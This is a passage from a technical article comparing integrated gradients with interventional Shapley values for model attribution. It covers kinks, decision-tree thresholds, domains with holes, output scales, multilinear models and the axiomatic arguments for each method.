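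For models with interactions, the axioms constrain attributions much less. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem by the economist Eric Friedman that path methods are the only ones that satisfy invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. Friedman's setting was cost sharing, where a cost does not fall as demand rises, so extending the theorem to models whose output can fall as a feature rises needs a separate argument. Even if we accept that extension, the axioms only narrow the choice to path methods, which excludes almost nothing for the product from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The path $(t, t^k)$ gives $x_1$ a share of $1/(k+1)$, which takes every value between 0 and 1 as $k$ varies over the positive numbers. Adding symmetry leaves only (1/2, 1/2) for this product, but the straight line and the average over orderings both satisfy symmetry and still give different attributions for $\min(x_1,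 x_2)$ between (0, 0) and (1, 3).

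## Where the smooth proof does not apply: kinks, steps, holes and changes of scale

The proof that path-independence means no interactions assumes a twice continuously differentiable model whose inputs fill a box. Networks with ReLUs have kinks, decision trees have jumps, and the data for many problems leave part of the box empty. In each case, the mixed partial derivatives can be zero wherever they exist, even though the attributions depend on the path.

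### Kinks

Attributions can depend on the path even when the mixed partial derivative is zero wherever it exists. A single ReLU is an example. Let $f = \max(0,\, x_1+x_2-1)$, with reference input (0, 0) and explained input (1, 1). The output is zero below the line $x_1+x_2=1$, and above it rises with slope 1 in each feature. Both partial derivatives are constant on each side of the line, so the mixed partial derivative is zero everywhere except on the line itself, where it does not exist. If $x_1$ moves first, the output stays at 0 until $x_2$ moves, and the attributions are (0, 1). The reverse order gives (1, 0). The product $x_1x_2$ gives the same two results.

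In the smooth proof, the integral of the mixed partial derivative over a rectangle equals the mixed difference. That equality fails here, but the mixed difference still works because it uses only values of $f$. It is $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$ on the unit square.

We can locate the interaction by replacing the ReLU with a smooth function whose slope rises from 0 to 1 over an interval of small width $\varepsilon$. The mixed partial derivative then exists everywhere, and it is about $1/\varepsilon$ in a thin strip around the line $x_1+x_2=1$ and zero elsewhere. The strip has an area of about $\varepsilon$ inside the unit square, so the integral is about 1 however small $\varepsilon$ is. In the limit, the whole interaction lies on the kink, so it doesn't show up in second derivatives at other points.

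The surface formula also still holds in this form, with each stretch of this kink contributing the range of $x_1$ that it covers. The part below the diagonal of the square runs from $x_1=0.5$ to $x_1=1$, so $x_1$ should get 1/2 more on the straight line than when it moves first. This matches the straight line's attributions of (1/2, 1/2).

A network of linear layers and ReLUs is linear on each of its pieces, so its mixed partial derivatives are zero wherever they exist, and computing them cannot reveal interactions between features. Whether the network is additive depends on the angles of its kinks. Because the model is continuous, crossing a kink changes the gradient only in the direction perpendicular to the kink. If the kink is perpendicular to the $x_1$ axis, as in $\max(0, x_1-0.5)+x_2$, only $\partial_1 f$ changes, and it changes at a fixed value of $x_1$. A slanted kink changes at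 least two partial derivatives, and a small rectangle centred on it has a nonzero mixed difference. The network is therefore additive on a box exactly when every kink inside the box is perpendicular to the axis of one feature.

The mixed difference gives a test for any function on a box, smooth or not. The function is additive exactly when, for every pair of features and every setting of the others, the mixed difference is zero on every rectangle. In an additive model the four terms cancel. For the converse, zero mixed differences mean that moving $x_i$ from one value to another has the same effect at every setting of the other features, since we can change those one at a time. Let $g_i(x_i)$ be the effect of moving feature $i$ from its reference value to $x_i$. Now go from $x'$ to $x$ one feature at a time and add up the effects:

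$$f(x) = f(x') + g_1(x_1) + \dots + g_n(x_n).$$

The test has to cover every rectangle. The function $x_1(1-x_1)x_2$ gives attributions of (0, 0) in both orders, and its mixed difference is zero on the whole unit square but 0.25 on the left half.

### Paths that run along a kink

The straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs along the kink in $\max(x_1,x_2)$ at $x_1=x_2$, so its attributions are undefined. Software still returns numbers because a programmer has to choose a slope for each kink in advance. Suppose the programmer chooses slope 0 for the ReLU at zero. If the maximum is written as $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, the computed gradient on the diagonal is (0, 1) and $x_2$ gets all the credit, but if it is written as $x_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$, $x_1$ gets all the credit. A routine that divides ties equally gives each input half the credit.

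The total is 1 in all three cases. This follows from a general result in *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning* (Bolte and Pauwels, 2019), which studies fields that assign a set of candidate gradients to each point instead of a single gradient. Such a field is conservative if its integral around every closed loop is zero, whichever candidate we take at each point. The integral along a path between two different points is then the change in output, again for any choice of candidates. Theorem 8 shows that automatic differentiation, which software uses to calculate gradients from the chain rule, produces a conservative field as long as the slopes for each elementary function come from a conservative field for that function. On straight segments, this result is the completeness property of integrated gradients.

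For the maximum, the candidate gradients on the diagonal are $(\lambda, 1-\lambda)$ with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. A small step $dt$ along the diagonal moves both features by $dt$ and changes the output by $\lambda\,dt + (1-\lambda)\,dt = dt$, whatever $\lambda$ is. The theorem guarantees only this sum, and $x_1$'s share of it is $\lambda$, which the programmer chooses. As in the smooth case, the whole gradient is conservative, but the single-feature fields need not be.

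A convention for the slope at a kink can even produce nonzero attributions for a model whose output is always 0. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-z) - z$ is zero for every $z$, but if software sets the slope of ReLU at its kink to 0, it calculates the function's derivative at $z=0$ as −1. If $z = x_1 - x_2$, then $z$ stays at 0 along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the attributions are −1 and +1. They sum to 0, so a completeness check will not reveal the error. Bolte and Pauwels allow for such cases, and one of their examples is a constant function with candidate slopes −1, 0 and 1 at the same point.

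This is unlikely to matter for most pairs of inputs. Bolte and Pauwels also show that, for programs made of the usual functions, automatic differentiation returns the true gradient except on finitely many surfaces of lower dimension, which a typical straight line crosses only at isolated points. The exceptions are lines along which two inputs stay tied. With a black reference image, for example, two pixels that are equally bright in the photograph stay equally bright along the whole line, so an operation that takes the larger of the two is always at its kink. Making one pixel slightly brighter then gives it all the credit. The average over orderings avoids this problem for the maximum, because it gives each feature about half the credit near a tie.

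In an additive model, these conventions do not matter if the software calculates each $g_i$ separately. A path can run along a kink of $g_i$ only by keeping $x_i$ fixed, and then the software multiplies the slope by a change in $x_i$ of zero.

### Jumps in decision trees

A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold and returns a fixed value for each combination of results. Its partial derivatives are zero wherever they exist, so integrated gradients with ordinary derivatives assigns zero to every feature, even if the output changes between the baseline and the input.

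*Generalized Integrated Gradients* (Merrill, Ward and colleagues, 2019) extends the straight-line method to such models. Suppose we replace a jump at a threshold on $x_2$ with a steep ramp that rises only with $x_2$. The partial derivative with respect to $x_1$ is zero on the ramp, so $x_2$ gets credit for the whole change, however steep the ramp is. But other sequences of ramps can converge to the same jump and divide the credit differently. The paper therefore adds axioms, such as that attributions depend only on the model's values near the path, and argues that only one method satisfies them all.

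The method follows the straight line from the reference input to the input being explained. Where the model is smooth, it integrates as usual. At each threshold, it credits the jump to the feature that crosses. It also handles mixed models, such as a neural network that takes the outputs of trees as its inputs. If the line crosses the thresholds of $k$ features at the same point, up to $2^k$ regions meet there. The method then splits the jump among these features using the Shapley formula, where $f(S)$ is the output in the region where only the features in $S$ have crossed.

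Hentschel (2026), in *TreeIG*, derives the same sum of jumps for trees without new axioms. The generalised derivative of a jump is an impulse, which is zero except at the threshold and whose integral is the size of the jump. The attribution of feature $j$ is therefore

$$A_j = \sum_{\text{crossings of } j} \big(f_{\text{after}} - f_{\text{before}}\big).$$

Completeness holds because each jump starts from the value where the previous one ended. Hentschel sees no canonical rule for simultaneous crossings and treats the average over orders as one reasonable convention among several, but Merrill and colleagues hold that the axioms determine the rule.

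The exact sum is much more accurate than numerical integration, which can miss a jump or count it too heavily. Hentschel tested a tree with one feature and five thresholds, whose output changed by 1. Numerical integration gave 0 with 5 points, 1.155 with 20 and 100, and 1.008 with 1,000. On a house-price model made of many trees, the sum of the attributions computed with 1,000 points differed from the change in output by a median of 86% of that change.

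Even an exactly calculated path integral can be a fragile explanation. Let $f = 1$ if $x_1 > 0.3$ and $x_2 > 0.6$, and $f = 0$ otherwise, again from (0, 0) to (1, 1). On the straight line, $x_1$ crosses its threshold at $t=0.3$, but the output stays at 0 because $x_2$ is still too low. At $t=0.6$, $x_2$ crosses its threshold and the output jumps to 1. The attributions are therefore (0, 1), although both conditions are necessary. The interventional Shapley value is (1/2, 1/2), since each feature gets all the credit in one of the two orders in which the features can change.

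For this tree, the whole interaction is concentrated at the point (0.3, 0.6). The mixed difference is 1 on any rectangle with that point in its interior and 0 on any rectangle that does not contain it. Two monotone paths give the same attributions if they pass the point on the same side. If they pass on opposite sides, all the credit moves from one feature to the other. The straight line and the path that changes $x_1$ first both pass below the point. If we lower the threshold on $x_2$ from 0.6 to 0.29, the straight line passes above the point and all the credit goes to $x_1$, even though the outputs at the corners of the unit square stay the same.

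Hentschel discusses a tree of this kind and rightly says that, for this path, all the credit goes to the feature that crosses its threshold later. The example comes up in a version of the method that uses only the model's outputs. The program evaluates the model at points along the line. Wherever the output changes between two neighbouring points, it moves each feature alone across the gap to find the one responsible. If the gap contains both thresholds, moving either feature alone does not change the output, and the program has to use a finer grid.

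### Yes/no features

Shapley originally considered games in which each player either takes part or stays out, which corresponds to features with values 0 and 1. Ward and colleagues claim that Generalized Integrated Gradients returns Shapley values when decision trees model such a game, because the method uses the Shapley formula at jumps.

The tree with two thresholds is a counterexample. Data that contain only zeros and ones cannot distinguish between thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, since all of them separate the zeros from the ones. The straight line does distinguish between them:

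| Threshold on $x_1$ | Threshold on $x_2$ | Straight line | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | (0, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | (1, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |

The claim holds if the line crosses all the thresholds at the same point. The regions around that point then correspond to the possible sets of changed features, and the formula for the jump is the same as the one for the interventional Shapley value. Equal thresholds do not guarantee a shared crossing point. If both thresholds are 0.3, a feature that rises from 0 to 1 crosses at $t=0.3$, but one that falls from 1 to 0 crosses at $t=0.7$. If every threshold is 0.5, all crossings happen at $t=0.5$.

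So the claim depends on how the software builds trees. Many programs put a threshold halfway between neighbouring data values, which is 0.5 for a yes/no feature. Extremely randomised trees, which Ward and colleagues use in their experiments, draw thresholds at random, so the line will almost never cross two features' thresholds at the same point. The claim relies on points where the line crosses several thresholds at once, but the tree algorithm that Ward and colleagues print leaves these points out. Including them can require over a million regions for 20 features, so they suggest sampling instead.

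Hentschel argues that values between 0 and 1 are less of a problem for trees than for smooth models, because a tree's output is constant between thresholds. He accepts that the position of a crossing has no meaning in itself. This is harmless for a feature that does not interact with others, but when two features interact, the positions determine which one crosses last, so the whole credit can depend on positions that are not determined by the data.

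### Domains with holes

The derivative test can fail even for a smooth model if its inputs do not fill a box. Suppose both features range from 0 to 3, but the middle square, where both lie between 1 and 2, is missing, which leaves a square ring. Let the output rise smoothly from 0 to 1 with $x_1$ along the top side and with $x_2$ up the right side. It is 0 on the left and bottom sides and 1 in the top right corner.

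At every point of the ring, the output changes with at most one feature, so the mixed partial derivative is zero. A path from the bottom left corner to the top right gives attributions of (1, 0) if it goes up the left side and along the top, but (0, 1) if it goes along the bottom and up the right side.

We cannot use Stokes' theorem to compare these routes, because any surface between them in the plane has to cover the hole. The elementary proof also fails. In that proof, we vary $x_2$ with $x_1$ fixed to show that $\partial_1 f$ depends only on $x_1$. At $x_1=1.5$, going from the bottom side to the top this way means entering the hole, and $\partial_1 f$ is zero on the bottom and positive on the top.

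We can also write this model as $s(x_1)\,s(x_2)$, where $s$ is a smooth function that is 0 up to 1, rises to 1 at 2 and then stays there. Its mixed partial derivative is $s'(x_1)\,s'(x_2)$, which is nonzero only in the hole. Filling in the hole differently would not remove the interaction, because the four corners of the hole belong to the ring, and the model's outputs there give a mixed difference of $1-0-0+0=1$.

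Cutting through the right side of the ring leaves a C shape with no hole. All paths inside it between the same endpoints give the same attributions, but the model is still not additive. To go from the bottom right corner to the top right, a path has to run left, up and back to the right. The output rises by 1 on the last stretch, so $x_1$ gets all the credit even though it ends at its starting value, and $x_2$ gets none. The equivalence between path-independence and additivity therefore requires a box, or at least a domain where we can hold any one feature fixed and still move between any two allowed settings of the others.

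A trained model usually has an output for every point of the box, but the data may cover only part of it. For example, analysts often represent the time of day by two features, the coordinates of a point on a circle, and there are no data inside the circle. An analyst who checks second derivatives only at data points can find no interaction and still get opposite attributions from two paths that both stay close to the data. On the ring, the straight line between the two corners gives (1/2, 1/2), but the output changes only while the line is in the hole, so these attributions depend entirely on model outputs where there are no data. Mixed differences are a better check, because only the corners of the rectangle have to lie where there are data. But if the features are so closely correlated that the data form a narrow diagonal band, only small rectangles fit, and interactions over larger ones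 depend on how the model extrapolates.

### The scale of the output

Whether features interact also depends on how we express the output. Many classifiers calculate the log-odds of an event, $\log(p/(1-p))$, and then convert them to the probability $p$. Suppose the log-odds are $4x_1 + 4x_2 - 2$. This function is additive, so each feature gets 4 on every path from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

The probability is about 0.12 at the reference input, 0.88 after either feature has moved, and 0.998 after both have. The feature that moves first gets most of the credit:

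| Path | Attributions of the log-odds | Attributions of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ first, then $x_2$ | (4, 4) | (0.76, 0.12) |
| $x_2$ first, then $x_1$ | (4, 4) | (0.12, 0.76) |
| Straight line | (4, 4) | (0.44, 0.44) |

In general, if $f$ is additive and we report $h(f)$ instead, the chain rule gives

$$\partial_{12}\, h(f) = h''(f)\; g_1'(x_1)\; g_2'(x_2).$$

Any curvature in $h$ creates an interaction wherever both features have an effect. Cheng points out that a strictly increasing $h$ still leaves the ranking of all items unchanged. For example, a lender who approves the top tenth of applicants makes the same decisions whether they are ranked by log-odds or by probability. But if the model is additive in log-odds, the attributions depend on the path only when they are computed for probabilities.

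Hentschel and Merrill and colleagues disagree about which scale to use. Hentschel recommends the raw score for boosted-tree classifiers, which add up the outputs of many trees on the log-odds scale. Classifiers that average probabilities or votes, such as random forests, have no such scale, and his method does not cover them. Merrill and colleagues argue for the scale on which people use the output. A doctor wants the probability that a treatment succeeds, and a lender who approves a fixed share of applicants needs each applicant's rank. Merrill and colleagues convert scores to ranks with a smoothed version of the share of applicants who score lower. These ranks suit the lender better than raw scores, but a curved conversion adds interactions that the raw score may not have, and those interactions make the attributions depend on the path.

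A change of the output's scale can also remove an interaction. From (1, 1) to (2, 3), the attributions for the product $x_1x_2$ are (1, 4) if $x_1$ moves first and (3, 2) if $x_2$ moves first. The logarithm of the product is $\log x_1 + \log x_2$, so its attributions are about (0.69, 1.10) on every path. Taking the logarithm works only while both features are positive. From (0, 0) to (1, 1), the product is 0 at three corners of the square and 1 at the fourth. After any strictly increasing change of scale $h$, the mixed difference is $h(1)-h(0)$, which is not zero, so the interaction remains. The same holds for the tree with two thresholds.

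### The choice of features

Changing the units of a single feature cannot create or remove an interaction, because a function of $x_i$ is still a function of one feature in the new units. But it can change which path is a straight line, and so change the attributions. If we record $u=\sqrt{x_2}$ instead of $x_2$, the product becomes $x_1u^2$. The straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) in the new units is the curve $(t, t^2)$ in the original features, and the attributions change from (1/2, 1/2) to (1/3, 2/3). For the tree with thresholds 0.3 and 0.6, replacing $x_2$ with its cube lowers the threshold on $x_2$ from 0.6 to 0.216, which reverses the order of the crossings and moves all the attribution from $x_2$ to $x_1$. Interventional Shapley values do not change, as Ward and colleagues note, because the ordering paths pass through the same corners in any units.

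Combining features has a larger effect, because it can make attributions depend on the path. The model $x_1^2 - x_2^2$ is additive. From (0, 0) to (2, 1) its output rises by 3, and the attributions are (4, −1) on every path. If we instead describe the inputs by their sum and difference, $u = x_1+x_2$ and $v = x_1-x_2$, the model becomes the product $uv$, and the inputs go from (0, 0) to (3, 1). The attributions to $u$ and $v$ are then (0, 3) if $u$ changes first, (3, 0) if $v$ changes first, and (1.5, 1.5) along the straight line. Analysts make a similar change of coordinates when they replace correlated features with principal components, which are weighted sums of the original features.

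The total is 3 in both descriptions because the change in output does not depend on the coordinates. Partial derivatives do depend on them, since each is taken with the other coordinates held fixed. The derivative with respect to $u$ measures how the output changes when $x_1$ and $x_2$ move together and their difference stays fixed.

The only smooth models that are additive in every rotated set of axes are linear functions plus a multiple of $x_1^2 + \dots + x_n^2$. If we turn the axes of $x_1$ and $x_2$ by 45 degrees, the new mixed partial derivative is half of $\partial_{11}f - \partial_{22}f$. This must be zero if the model is additive in the new axes, so the two second derivatives must be equal. Since the model is also additive in the original axes, $\partial_{11}f$ depends only on $x_1$ and $\partial_{22}f$ only on $x_2$, so both must be constant. The same argument applies to every pair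 of features, so every $\partial_{ii}f$ equals the same constant.

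## When the straight line and the average over orderings agree

All paths give the same attributions only if the model is additive, but the straight line and the average over orderings can agree even when it is not. For the product $x_1x_2$, both give (1/2, 1/2) from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Agreement between these two methods is therefore a weaker condition than agreement between all paths, and it is what matters when choosing between integrated gradients and the interventional Shapley value.

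### Products of two features

Theorem 2 of Ward and colleagues covers models that add products of two features to an additive part:

$$f(x) = c + \sum_i g_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} m_{ij}\,x_ix_j ,$$

where the $m_{ij}$ are constants. For these models, the two methods give the same attributions between any two inputs. The additive part makes no difference to the comparison, because its attributions are the same on every path.

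With two features, the mixed partial derivative is the constant $m_{12}$. By the surface formula, the attributions on two paths differ by $m_{12}$ times the signed area between the paths. The straight line cuts the rectangle between the two inputs into two triangles of equal area, and each ordering path follows the outer edges of one triangle. If $x_1$ moves first, its attribution therefore differs from the straight line's by $m_{12}$ times the area of a triangle. If it moves last, the difference has the same size and the opposite sign, so the average over the two orderings equals the straight line's attribution. Ward and colleagues add that this works for any two paths that enclose equal areas on opposite sides of the line. For the product, the curves $(t, t^2)$ and $(t^2, t)$ give (1/3, 2/3) and (2/3, 1/3), which also average to (1/2, 1/2).

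For more features, they pair each order with its reverse and connect each ordering path to the straight line with a strip of triangles. Reversing the order gives triangles of the same shapes with the opposite orientation, and since the mixed partial derivatives are constant, the contributions of the two strips cancel. We can also see this by projecting the paths onto the plane of two features $x_i$ and $x_j$. The straight line becomes the diagonal of a rectangle. An order in which $x_i$ comes before $x_j$ follows the two edges on one side of the diagonal, and the reverse order follows the two edges on the other side, so the argument for two features applies in every such plane.

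For these models, one order and its reverse are therefore enough to calculate the interventional Shapley value exactly. With ten features, this takes 20 model evaluations, even though there are 3,628,800 possible orders.

### Products of any number of features

The straight line and the average over orderings can also agree for a product of three features. For $x_1x_2x_3$, the straight line from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1) gives each feature $\int_0^1 t^2\,dt = 1/3$. On an ordering path, the output stays at 0 until the last feature moves, and that feature gets all the credit. Each feature comes last in two of the six orders, so its average is also 1/3. Ward and colleagues' theorem is correct, but they describe its scope too narrowly when they say the agreement is "limited to those built with two-feature products".

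The proof by reversed orders does not extend to this model, because $\partial_{12} f = x_3$ is not constant and the triangles no longer cancel in pairs. For example, the orders 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1 average to (1/2, 0, 1/2). The average agrees with the straight line only when we take it over all six orders.

Before Ward and colleagues wrote, Sun and Sundararajan (2011) proved in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* that the two methods agree between every pair of inputs if and only if the model is the sum of a multilinear function and an additive one. A multilinear function is a sum of products in which no feature has a power above one, such as $3x_1x_2 - x_1x_3x_4$.

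Many accounting formulas are multilinear. In one of Sun and Sundararajan's examples, a firm buys goods abroad, and its expenditure is the amount times the foreign price times the exchange rate. The amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so expenditure rises from 4 to 90. If we multiply each change by the partial derivative at the final values, we get 18, 82.5 and 30, which sum to 130.5 instead of 86. Both the straight line and the average over orderings give

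$$A_1 = (x_1 - x_1')\,\frac{2x_2'x_3' + 2x_2x_3 + x_2'x_3 + x_2x_3'}{6},$$

with similar formulas for the other two features. The numerator has one term for each of the six orders: in two of them $x_1$ moves first, in two it moves last, and in the other two it moves between $x_2$ and $x_3$. The attributions are about 8.6 for the amount, 62.3 for the price and 15.1 for the exchange rate, and they sum to 86.

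A direct calculation for a product of $n$ features uses up to $2^n$ corners of the box. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* gives an algorithm that needs only about $n^2$ steps per feature.

### Random switching times and Owen's extension

To see why multilinearity is enough, suppose each feature jumps from its reference value to its final value at a time chosen uniformly at random between 0 and 1, independently of the others. All orders are then equally likely, so a feature's expected attribution is its interventional Shapley value. At time $t$, each feature has jumped with probability $t$, so its expected value is $x_i' + t(x_i - x_i')$, its position on the straight line.

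If the features are independent, the expected value of a product of different features is the product of their expected values. The expected value of a multilinear function is therefore its value at the expected features. This also applies to $\partial_i f$, which is a multilinear function of the other features. So if feature $i$ jumps at time $t$, the output changes on average by

$$(x_i - x_i')\;\partial_i f\big(x' + t(x-x')\big).$$

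Every jump time between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so the expected attribution is the integral of this expression from 0 to 1, which is the formula for integrated gradients.

The same reasoning explains the fractions in the textbook Shapley formula. At time $t$, the probability that exactly the features in $S$ have jumped, among those other than $i$, is $t^{|S|}(1-t)^{n-|S|-1}$. Integrating this from 0 to 1 gives $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!/n!$.

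The game theorist Guillermo Owen used this connection in 1972 for cooperative games. A game gives a value $v(S)$ for each set $S$ of players, but no values in between, so it has no gradient to integrate. Owen's multilinear extension supplies the missing values:

$$F(p) = \sum_S v(S)\prod_{i\in S}p_i\prod_{i\notin S}(1-p_i).$$

The extension is the expected value of the game when each player $i$ joins independently with probability $p_i$. Sun and Sundararajan explain that applying the straight-line method to the extension gives the Shapley value of the game.

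We can do the same with any model. Take its outputs at the corners of the box between the two inputs, and let $\hat f$ be the multilinear function with those outputs. The interventional Shapley value $\phi_i$ depends only on the corners, so it is the same for $f$ and $\hat f$. For $\hat f$ it equals integrated gradients. It follows that

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(f) - \phi_i(f) = \mathrm{IG}_i(f - \hat f).$$

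For example, when $f = x_1^2x_2$, the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives $x_1$ an attribution of $\int_0^1 2t\cdot t\,dt = 2/3$ and $x_2$ an attribution of $\int_0^1 t^2\,dt = 1/3$. In both orders, the feature that moves second gets all the credit, so the interventional Shapley value is (1/2, 1/2). The model has the same outputs as $x_1x_2$ at the corners of the square, so $\hat f = x_1x_2$ and $f - \hat f = -x_1(1-x_1)x_2$. We found earlier that the straight line gives $x_1(1-x_1)x_2$ attributions of (−1/6, 1/6), so it gives $f - \hat f$ attributions of (1/6, −1/6). This is the difference between (2/3, 1/3) and (1/2, 1/2).

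### Why other models disagree

The proof of the converse in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* starts with two features and uses Stokes' theorem. If the methods agree, $\partial_{12} f$ has the same integral over the triangles on either side of the straight line. This holds for every rectangle, including the two half-sized rectangles along the diagonal of a larger one. Subtracting their triangles from the large triangles leaves the upper left and lower right quarters, so $\partial_{12} f$ has the same integral over both.

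Repeating this with rectangles that each sit one step further to the right and down extends the equality along a staircase of cells, from any small cell to another at any distance. Because the cells can be as small as we like and have any proportions, $\partial_{12} f$ has the same value at both ends of the staircase. For a staircase that goes up and to the right, we use pairs of inputs between which $x_2$ falls as $x_1$ rises. So $\partial_{12} f$ is constant, and $f$ is a multiple of $x_1x_2$ plus an additive function.

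With more features, we hold all but two of them fixed and apply this result. It shows that $\partial_{ij} f$ does not depend on $x_i$ or $x_j$, although it can depend on other features, as in $x_1x_2x_3$. It follows that the second derivative $\partial_{ii} f$ depends only on $x_i$. Integrating $\partial_{11} f$ twice gives

$$f = g_1(x_1) + x_1\,h + p,$$

where $h$ and $p$ are functions of the other features. The condition on the other second derivatives makes $h$ multilinear. It also applies to $p$, which has one feature fewer, so we can repeat the argument until no features are left.

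This gives a simple derivative test for smooth models. A model is additive if each first derivative $\partial_i f$ depends only on $x_i$, and the straight line and the average over orderings agree if each second derivative $\partial_{ii} f$ depends only on $x_i$. The lender's score from the earlier example contains the term $-\text{debts}/\text{income}$, whose second derivative with respect to income is $-2\,\text{debts}/\text{income}^3$. This depends on debts, so the methods disagree. Income gets −0.327 from the straight line and −0.3125 from the average over orderings.

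The converse requires agreement between every pair of inputs, and Sun and Sundararajan note that their proof relies on this. Analysts usually keep one reference input, and then the methods can agree for other models too. For $x_1^2x_2^2$ with reference input (0, 0), both methods give each feature half the credit for every explained input. But from (1, 0) to (2, 1), the straight line gives about (1.17, 2.83) and the average over orderings gives (1.5, 2.5). So even if the two methods agree on an entire dataset with one reference input, the model may not be multilinear plus additive.

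| Model | Straight line | Average over orderings | Methods agree between all inputs | All paths agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1^2 + x_2^3$ | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | yes | yes |
| $x_1x_2$ | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) | yes | no |
| $x_1x_2x_3$ | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | yes | no |
| $x_1^2x_2^2$ | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) | no | no |
| $x_1^2x_2$ | (2/3, 1/3) | (1/2, 1/2) | no | no |

The attributions in the table are for a path from all zeros to all ones.

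### From axioms to paths

If the methods disagree, we need a reason to prefer one. Much of the literature bases that choice on axioms, starting from Friedman's 2004 theorem on cost sharing. In that setting, costs never fall as demand rises, and nobody pays a negative share. Friedman proved that any method that divides the whole cost and satisfies the additivity and dummy axioms is a weighted average over monotone paths. The weights can depend on the demands but not on the cost function.

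Sundararajan and colleagues applied this theorem to deep networks, but Lundstrom and colleagues showed that it fails there. A network's output can fall as a feature rises, so attributions must be allowed to be negative, and then the axioms no longer exclude non-monotone paths. For example, the earlier roundabout path from (0, 0) to (1, 0) gives $x_2$ an attribution of −1 for the product. No average over monotone paths can do this, because the product never falls on the unit square when either feature rises.

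Lundstrom and colleagues repair the theorem by adding another axiom, non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no feature gets a negative attribution if the output never falls as the features move towards their final values. With this axiom, the methods that satisfy completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages over monotone paths, for continuously differentiable models. The proof adds a linear function steep enough to make the model non-decreasing, which is possible because a smooth model has bounded slopes on a closed box. Friedman's theorem then applies to the sum, and linearity allows us to subtract the linear function's known attributions. They left open whether, without the extra axiom, every method that satisfies the other three is an average over paths, monotone or not.

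The repaired theorem still allows both the straight line and the average over orderings. Sun and Sundararajan show that five axioms determine a unique method for models that are multilinear plus additive: additivity, a version of dummy, anonymity (relabelling the features makes no difference), conditional nonnegativity (a feature that rises gets no negative attribution if the output never falls with it) and affine scale invariance (attributions stay the same if we change a feature's unit or zero point, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius). Both methods satisfy these axioms for every smooth model, so we can't use the axioms to decide between them for a model like $x_1^2x_2$. Any argument for one method has to add an axiom that the other violates.

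### The case for the straight line

The original argument for integrated gradients was that the straight line is the only single path that preserves symmetry. Symmetry means that two features get equal attributions if they are interchangeable in the model and have the same starting and final values. Lerma and Lucas (2021) found other paths with this property. One such path comes from serial cost sharing, and Ward and colleagues include it in their comparison. All features advance at the same rate and each stops when it reaches its final value, so interchangeable features with equal values move together. For the product from (0, 0) to (1, 3), this path gives (1/2, 5/2), while the straight line gives (3/2, 3/2).

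Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, repair this argument by adding affine scale invariance. The serial path violates it. If we measure $x_2$ in units three times as large, the explained input becomes (1, 1) and the path becomes the straight line. Under affine scale invariance, every path must be a stretched copy of one path from all zeros to all ones. On that path every feature goes from 0 to 1, so symmetry makes them move together along the diagonal. However, the theorem assumes a single monotone path, which excludes the average over orderings from the start. They justify this assumption on grounds of computational efficiency.

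Two of their other characterizations do not assume a path. One uses proportionality, which requires each feature's attribution to be proportional to its value when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the reference input is zero. Suppose two people invest 1 and 3 dollars in the same fund, and the return is $(x_1+x_2)^3 = 64$. The straight line gives them 16 and 48, while the average over orderings gives them 19 and 45. If the second person splits the 3 dollars equally among three accounts, each of the four accounts gets 16 by symmetry, so the average over orderings gives that person 48.

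The other characterization uses symmetric monotonicity, which compares attributions per unit of change. If one model's output never rises faster with $x_i$ than another's rises with $x_j$, then $x_i$ must not get more per unit than $x_j$. For the fund, the two slopes are equal everywhere, so both investors must get the same amount per dollar. The straight line gives both 16 per dollar, but the average over orderings gives one 19 and the other 15.

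The fund illustrates a more general property of the straight line. Suppose we replace a group of features with linear combinations of them, such as their sum and difference. The straight line does not change. The partial derivative with respect to a feature outside the group is also the same in both descriptions, because it is taken with the whole group held fixed. That feature's attribution therefore stays the same, and by completeness so does the group's total. For example, a pixel's total attribution is the same whether we record red, green and blue values or any invertible linear encoding of them.

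The average over orderings does not have this property, even for $x_1x_2x_3$. If we replace $x_1$ and $x_2$ with the features $u = x_1+x_2$ and $v = x_1-x_2$, the model becomes $\frac14(u^2-v^2)x_3$, and the path in $(u, v, x_3)$ runs from (0, 0, 0) to (2, 0, 1). The feature $v$ gets no credit because it has the same value at both ends. Whichever of $u$ and $x_3$ moves last gets all the credit, so the average attribution of $x_3$ rises from 1/3 to 1/2. On the straight line, it stays at 1/3.

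The main objection is that the straight line depends on the scale on which we record each feature. Equal treatment per unit makes sense for dollars in a fund, but it is less clear why a model that uses age and income should treat a year like a thousand dollars. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves say that proportionality looks more sensible in cost sharing than for machine learning models. They also use the example $x_1^{100}x_2$, with both features starting at zero. The straight line gives $x_1$ 100/101 of the credit, in proportion to its exponent, and they call the Shapley value's equal split naive. But if we record $u = x_1^{100}$ instead of $x_1$, the model becomes the product $ux_2$, and the straight line also splits the credit equally. Since the exponent depends on how we record the feature, it isn't enough reason by itself to give $x_1$ more credit.

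### The case for the orderings

As we saw earlier, interventional Shapley values do not change under any increasing rescaling of a single feature. This matters for features without a natural scale, such as sound, which we can record as power or in decibels. The economists Sprumont and Wang call this property ordinal invariance. The title of one of their papers states a converse for cost sharing: *Ordinal additive cost-sharing methods must be random order values*. Random order values are weighted averages over orderings, and equal weights give the Shapley value.

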